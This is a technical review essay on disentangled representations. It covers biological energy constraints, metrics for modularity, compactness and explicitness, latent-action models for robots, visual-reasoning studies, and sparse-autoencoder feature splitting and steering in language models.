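Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), show in theory and in experiments why these two constraints lead single neurons to respond to single factors. Their proof covers data that mix independent factors linearly. It requires non-negative latents and a penalty on energy, which in their models includes both activity and weights. The weight penalty is necessary because the network could otherwise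 shrink every latent and compensate with larger weights.

Two factors are enough to see how it works. Let a and b be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A code may rotate them by an angle θ, and then adds a constant to each latent so that it never goes below zero. Measuring energy as the average squared activity, summed over both latents, gives

$$\text{energy} = \frac{8}{3} + 2\,|\sin 2\theta|$$

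The energy is lowest, at 2.67, when θ is 0° or 90° and each latent tracks one factor. It rises to 4.67 at 45° because a and b are sometimes at their lowest together, so a latent that adds them needs a larger constant to stay non-negative. Without the non-negativity requirement, no constants are needed and every rotation has the same energy. This applies to an ordinary VAE, because its KL term includes a penalty on squared activity but its latents can be negative.

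This result depends on extreme values of the factors occurring together. Suppose |a| + |b| never exceeds 1, so the two factors are never extreme at the same time. If all permitted pairs are equally common, a and b are still uncorrelated, but the penalty is 2.33 for one latent per factor and only 1.33 for the 45° mixture. Correlation alone doesn't give a rotation a lower penalty as long as all the extreme combinations occur. When some combinations are missing from the data, the same training pressure can therefore make the code less modular.

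Recent theoretical work examines when the solution is unique. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), the limit on energy use fixes the scale of the activity, and non-negativity removes the freedom to rotate it. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) proves that under a condition called tight scattering, every optimal network has the same single-neuron responses. It also notes that neurons disconnected from the output can distort comparisons between networks, but that regularisation keeps their activity low.

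Limiting energy does not always produce a compact code. A network with nonlinear units can store the positive part of a in one latent and the negative part in another. The average energy is then 1/3, compared with 4/3 for a single latent that stores a + 1, and a linear probe recovers a exactly by subtraction. If the penalty on the weights is weak enough, the two-latent code has a lower total penalty, so training can favor a code that is modular and explicit but not compact.

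In the 2023 comparison by Hsu and colleagues, BioAE, an autoencoder with these constraints, had higher modularity than the plain autoencoder (0.54 against 0.40) and higher compactness (0.36 against 0.26), but lower explicitness (0.75 against 0.81). The trade-off was largest on Isaac3D, where modularity was 0.63 against 0.42 and explicitness was 0.65 against 0.80. Images are not linear mixtures of their factors, so the proof does not rule out a loss of explicitness.

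### Groups of latents for robot actions

*GDLAM* (2026) imposes modularity on whole groups of latents. The model learns *latent actions*, codes for what changed between two video frames, from videos that don't include the robot's commands. It has four groups of 32 latents. Each group has its own KL penalty and a learned mask that limits which parts of the image the group can affect. Other penalties push the groups towards perpendicular directions, keep unneeded groups and masks small, and separate one group for slowly changing appearance from the three for movement.

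The evaluation uses seven factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. GDLAM scored 0.86 for modularity, 0.68 for MIG and 0.88 for DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60 for the best of five earlier models. A linear probe recovered the robot's actions from GDLAM's full code with the lowest error, so the grouping did not appear to reduce explicitness.

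These figures are weaker evidence of separate factors than they look. The modularity score pools the latents in each group, and with only four groups, the seven factors cannot each have their own. A group that carries equal information about two of the seven factors still scores 0.83. If three groups held two factors each and the fourth held one, the average would be 0.88, slightly above GDLAM's result. That result is therefore compatible with groups that mix factors in pairs. The earlier models count as a single group, so their modularity scores measure only how unevenly the code represents the seven factors, not whether the factors are separated within it.

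The MIG is also hard to reconcile with the paper's information estimates. With 20 equally filled bins, each movement factor has about 4.3 bits of entropy. For an average gap of 0.68, the best latent for a movement factor would have to carry about 2.7 bits on average. Yet one estimator gives only 1.24 bits for the information in the whole code about all seven factors together. That estimate may be far too low, because the estimator loses accuracy in high dimensions, or the paper may have pooled latents before computing the gap.

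Varying the number of groups gives a better comparison, because the rest of the model stays the same.

| Groups | Latents | DCI disentanglement | Information about actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.85 | 1.22 |

Disentanglement and information rose together up to four groups, with no sign of a trade-off. But each added group also lengthened the code by 32 latents, and the extra length could by itself increase the information. It could also inflate the disentanglement score, since DCI can rise with length even when the latents are no better separated. A single group of 128 latents would have been a useful control.

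Interventions provide the best evidence for the grouping. When the researchers disturbed one group, the average response was 0.91 in that group's own image regions and 0.05 in those of the other groups. A network trained to predict each group from the other three reached an average R² of only 0.14. The groups are therefore largely distinct, even if each may contain several factors.

It is less certain which penalty achieves this, because the paper's two sets of ablations give different results. Removing the penalty that separates appearance from movement lowers disentanglement to 0.64 in one table and 0.83 in the other. In both tables, removing the penalty that encourages perpendicular groups lowers disentanglement from 0.88 to 0.61.

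## Which criteria matter for prediction, reasoning and steering

When training improves one criterion but weakens another, the loss matters only for tasks that depend on the weakened one. Linear classification, solving visual puzzles with a neural network and changing a language model's tone use a representation in different ways, and they do not all depend on the same criteria.

### Prediction with simple models

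In 2022 Eastwood and colleagues tested which of their scores best predicted how useful a code would be to a simple model learning a new task. They trained plain autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs on MPI3D with 10 or 50 latents and five random seeds each, which gave 30 codes. Seven of the 14 tasks were to predict a weighted sum of all seven factors, with random weights between 0 and 1. The other seven were to decide whether a particular factor was above its median. For these tasks they used deliberately weak models, either linear models or random forests with a maximum depth of ten.

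Explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the average performance of the linear models and at 0.88 with that of the forests. With the neural-network probes, disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly with performance.

For the linear models, the design of the tasks makes this result almost inevitable. If y = Mz is a weighted sum of the factors z, the best linear prediction of y from the code is the same weighted sum of the best linear predictions of the factors:

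$$\hat y = M \hat z, \qquad y - \hat y = M (z - \hat z)$$

The errors on the factors therefore determine the errors on the task. An invertible linear mixing of the latents changes neither set of errors, so with enough data a linear model predicts as well from the rotated code (a − b, a + b) as from the identity code, despite the rotated code's low modularity. The regression tasks are also similar to one another because all the weights are positive. Any two of the seven targets have a correlation of roughly 0.75 if the factors are independent and on the same scale.

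The 0.96 may also partly reflect the difference in code length, since longer codes tend to be more explicit. If some codes had lost factors, explicitness would have predicted performance less well, because even an empty code gets a perfect explicitness score.

Eastwood and colleagues also scored codes on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars that vary in type, azimuth and camera elevation, but did not run these tasks on it. With neural-network probes, the features of a pretrained image classifier had an explicitness of 0.86, against 0.80 for a VAE. With random-wave probes, the classifier features scored 0.65 and the VAE 0.87, the same reversal as on MPI3D-Real. Linearly mixed copies of the true factors scored 1.00 with neural networks and 0.78 with forests, which split on one latent at a time. Explicitness is therefore a useful guide to prediction when the probe resembles the model that will use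 the code. Modularity matters more for decision trees than the linear results suggest.

Reinforcement learning tasks are a less artificial test. According to Eastwood and colleagues, Träuble and colleagues (2022) also found only a weak correlation between disentanglement and performance when neural networks learned these tasks from a representation.

### Visual reasoning

In 2019 van Steenkiste and colleagues studied puzzles that require comparing several images and resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of IQ test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing and chooses among six candidates, so guessing succeeds one time in six. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row, and they are the same factors in every row. For example, each row might have a single object colour and a single background colour while everything else varies. The solver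 must work out which factors these are from the two complete rows, then find the candidate that continues the pattern in the third.

The images came from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. Six VAE variants, six settings for each, five random seeds and two datasets gave 360 encoders. For each encoder, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained ten puzzle solvers, 3,600 in total. The solver, a Wild Relation Network, compares the panels' codes in pairs, adds up the results and scores each candidate answer. Each solver trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new puzzles per step.

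Disentangled codes mainly helped the puzzle solvers learn faster. During the first 20,000 training steps, which already covered 640,000 puzzles, Z-diff and a similar metric introduced with FactorVAE had high rank correlations with accuracy. DCI disentanglement had a slightly lower correlation, and the two compactness scores, MIG and SAP, had relatively weak ones. The advantage of higher-scoring codes shrank with training. By 100,000 steps, none of these scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error had become a better predictor.

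Modularity may help because the solver must check whether a factor is the same in two panels. If one latent copies size, two discs of the same size have the same value on that latent, whatever their colours. In the rotated code, both latents differ when the colours differ, and the solver must learn to combine these differences to tell that the sizes match. A second copy of size would do no harm, which may be why the compactness scores were weaker predictors. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest another reason, that MIG and SAP may rank codes poorly when they are only partly disentangled.

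Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement scores correlated with accuracy at classifying single factors. Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that some of these scores partly measure explicitness, which could have produced the correlation even if disentanglement itself gave no benefit.

The puzzle experiment does not settle whether modularity or explicitness accounts for accuracy on the puzzles. The accuracy of a logistic regression on single factors, which is close to an explicitness score, also correlated positively with puzzle accuracy. The two best predictors of puzzle accuracy were metrics that test only which factor stayed fixed, not its value, so they are less directly related to explicitness. But Z-diff is not a clean measure of modularity either, since it can give mixed latents a perfect score. A better test would train solvers on each code and on a rotated copy. Rotation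 does not change how well a linear readout can recover the factors, so if solvers learned more slowly at first on the rotated copy, lower linear explicitness could not be the cause.

The benefit may also depend on the task. Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that Locatello and colleagues found no evidence of faster learning on a much simpler task.

### Sparse autoencoders and split features

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a vector of activations, and a single entry in that vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector x as a much longer one, f, in which few entries should be active at a time, and then rebuilds x from it:

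$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. Instead of using this penalty, a Top-K autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call the entries of f *features*. In the terms used so far, f is an overcomplete code, its features are latents, and concepts such as past tense are factors.

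In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored codes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on all three criteria, then tested whether the features could control each concept separately. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often in training. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

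Every kind of SAE had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, a pattern called *feature splitting*. Mueller and colleagues measured the spread with linear probes limited to k features. The probes stopped improving much at about 10 features for most of the SAEs, but were still improving at 50 for the ReLU SAEs.

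The ReLU result may not apply to better-tuned SAEs, because the ReLU SAEs tested were barely sparse. On average, almost half of their features were active on Pythia and about half on Gemma, compared with 2.4% and 0.6% for the Top-K SAEs.

Splitting a concept across several features can produce this pattern of scores. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science, and ten features each respond only to a different tenth of the science sentences. One might respond to sentences about scientists, another to sentences about theories. The code is modular because each feature is perfectly selective, and explicit because adding up all ten recovers the concept exactly. But each feature alone has a correlation of only 0.28 with "science".

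In a code of 5,000 features, roughly the length of the Top-K codes for Pythia, importance spread evenly over ten features would still give a completeness of 0.73, and a completeness of 0.5 would correspond to an even spread over about 70. A low score therefore suggests that many more than ten features carry some importance. A linear probe improves little beyond ten features, and many of the others may be redundant.

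A concept could also be spread out because it has several dimensions, as an angle does, but this does not seem to be the explanation for Mueller and colleagues' sentences. To allow for such concepts, they cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) and separate each concept into its values, such as "science" or "not science", before correlating features with concepts. A linear probe on the original activations detected each value almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the other concepts. One direction was thus enough for each value in the language model, and the SAEs probably caused the spread.

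The high disentanglement scores call for more caution. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement rises with code length even for thoroughly mixed codes, and the high-scoring codes had hundreds of features per concept value. The original activations scored lower, but they were also much shorter, so a mixed code as long as the high-scoring ones would have been a better comparison.

### Steering one concept at a time

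*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its largest activation in the training data. They rebuilt the activations, added back the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and let the model continue. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

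Given the earlier scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. If steering failed, they expected the cause to be low completeness, with a single feature having too little influence on its own concept. Steering did shift the target concept in the intended direction, but it also shifted many unrelated concepts.

They summarised the effects with two ratios. If S_ij is the change in concept value j when one steers the feature for value i, then

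$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ji}|}$$

Both sums leave out the values of the same concept, so steering "science" doesn't lower either score by making "news" less likely. Selectivity is high when a feature mostly affects its own concept, and independence is high when other concepts' features have little effect on that concept. A score of 1 means the intended effect equals the unintended effects combined, and scores can be higher than 1. The table gives the averages. A shift SAE learns from differences between the activations of two sentences.

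| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

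These ratios make the side effects on any single concept look larger than they are, because each ratio divides the intended effect by the total effect on seven to nine other concepts. A feature that moved every concept equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.84, the typical unintended effect is about 15% of the intended one. At 0.29, it is between 38% and 49%, which is too much for changing only the sentiment of a text. Some individual concepts did much better than average, with the best independence score being 1.67, for a shift SAE on Gemma.

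A stronger correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity. The Top-K SAE's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. The features barely interacted, yet each affected several concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 0.8, while the sentiment feature raises them by 0.5 and 2, respectively. Steering both raises them by 2.5 and 2.8, the sums of the separate effects, even though each feature affects both concepts.

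Additive side effects are predictable, so a user might be able to cancel them. If the effects also scaled with the strength of steering, steering with 0.56 times the science feature minus 0.22 times the sentiment feature would raise science by 1 and leave sentiment unchanged. However, the user would have to measure every concept that mattered, and Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations.

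### Why correlations do not guarantee control

The scores for modularity, compactness and explicitness depend on how the encoder turns activations into features. Steering instead adds a feature's decoder direction to the activations, and its effect depends on how later layers of the model use the changed activations.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, and the model stores science s along the direction (1, 0) and positive sentiment p along (0.6, 0.8):

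$$x = s\,(1,\, 0) + p\,(0.6,\, 0.8)$$

An encoder can recover both concepts exactly, with p = x₂/0.8 and s = x₁ − 0.75x₂. If the concepts are independent, this code gets perfect scores on all three criteria. But suppose a later layer estimates sentiment by projecting x onto (0.6, 0.8). Its estimate is p + 0.6s, so raising s by 5 raises the estimate by 3. If the layer used x₂/0.8 instead, changing s would have no effect on the estimate. The features and their scores are the same in both cases, so the scores don't determine whether steering s changes the layer's estimate of sentiment.

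A feature can also detect a concept without controlling it. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with features chosen by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes. Steering generally had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, so choosing more influential features did not solve the problem.

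The strength of the intervention may also have contributed to the spillover. The correlational scores come from natural activations, whereas steering pushed each feature to five times its observed maximum. Measuring selectivity at lower strengths would show how much of the spillover comes from these extreme values. The sentences were also simple and covered only four categorical concepts, so the figures are not estimates of how often steering fails on ordinary text.

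### Nearly perpendicular features

In the two-number example, the spillover comes from the overlap of 0.6 between the two directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce such overlaps. They assume that the model reads each feature as in the first case above, by measuring how far the activations point along that feature's direction. They then compare the output after a change of size δ to one feature with the output if no feature interfered with another. If the active features are random and independent, with values that average zero, the mean squared difference satisfies

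$$\text{average error} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, \|A\|^2\, (d - 1)\, \mu\, (K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

Here μ is the average squared overlap between the unit-length directions of two different features. K is the number of active features out of d, σ² is their variance, and A describes how the features affect the output. If all the directions were perpendicular, μ and the error would be zero.

An overcomplete code cannot make all its feature directions perpendicular, because a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. With ten times as many features as dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 9 on average. Interference can still be small in practice if only a few features are active at once.

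Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features, 20 of them active at a time, and penalised overlap between the decoder directions. They placed it halfway through Gemma 2 2B and retrained other parts of the model around it on mathematical problems. They swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another in 3,960 test cases. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

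The evidence for less spillover is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original wording remained, in the same order, after the swap. This share rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and the two milder penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. A name is also easy to isolate in a word problem because the answer does not depend on it. The experiment therefore supports using perpendicular directions to make a chosen change succeed more often, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevent the side effects in Mueller's experiment.

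A feature's label does not fully predict its effect. In one example, replacing the feature for the name Mike with one that responds to text about aquariums made the model write about "Aquaman", though it still solved the problem correctly.

### Losing some of the latents

Users may also want a code that still works after some of its latents are lost. In *LatentVerse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial codes with 64 latents and ten possible labels. They removed up to half of the latents, starting with those with the highest variance, and measured how accurately a model could still predict the label.

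| Code | Accuracy with all latents | Accuracy with half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Spread out, correlated latents | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Spread out, sparse information | 0.62 | 0.18 |

When some latents were lost, the compact code and one of the two non-compact codes lost most of their accuracy. The other non-compact code was robust because its latents were correlated, so the remaining ones repeated much of what the lost ones had contained. Spreading information over more latents therefore helps only if some of it is repeated.

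The difference between copies and parts is even larger if latents disappear at random. If each latent independently has a 50% chance of being lost, a factor in a single latent survives half the time, and a factor with ten copies survives 99.9% of the time. A factor split into ten parts, all necessary, survives intact 0.1% of the time. A compactness score that treats copies and parts alike cannot be used to predict which of these will happen.

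Alafrange and colleagues call the average proportion of accuracy lost in this test "compactness". The three codes score 0.47, 0.03 and 0.35, so the sparse code appears fairly compact even though they built it not to be. The score measures how fragile a code is, not how many latents carry a factor.

For steering, redundancy is a disadvantage, because a user has to change all the copies of a factor together.
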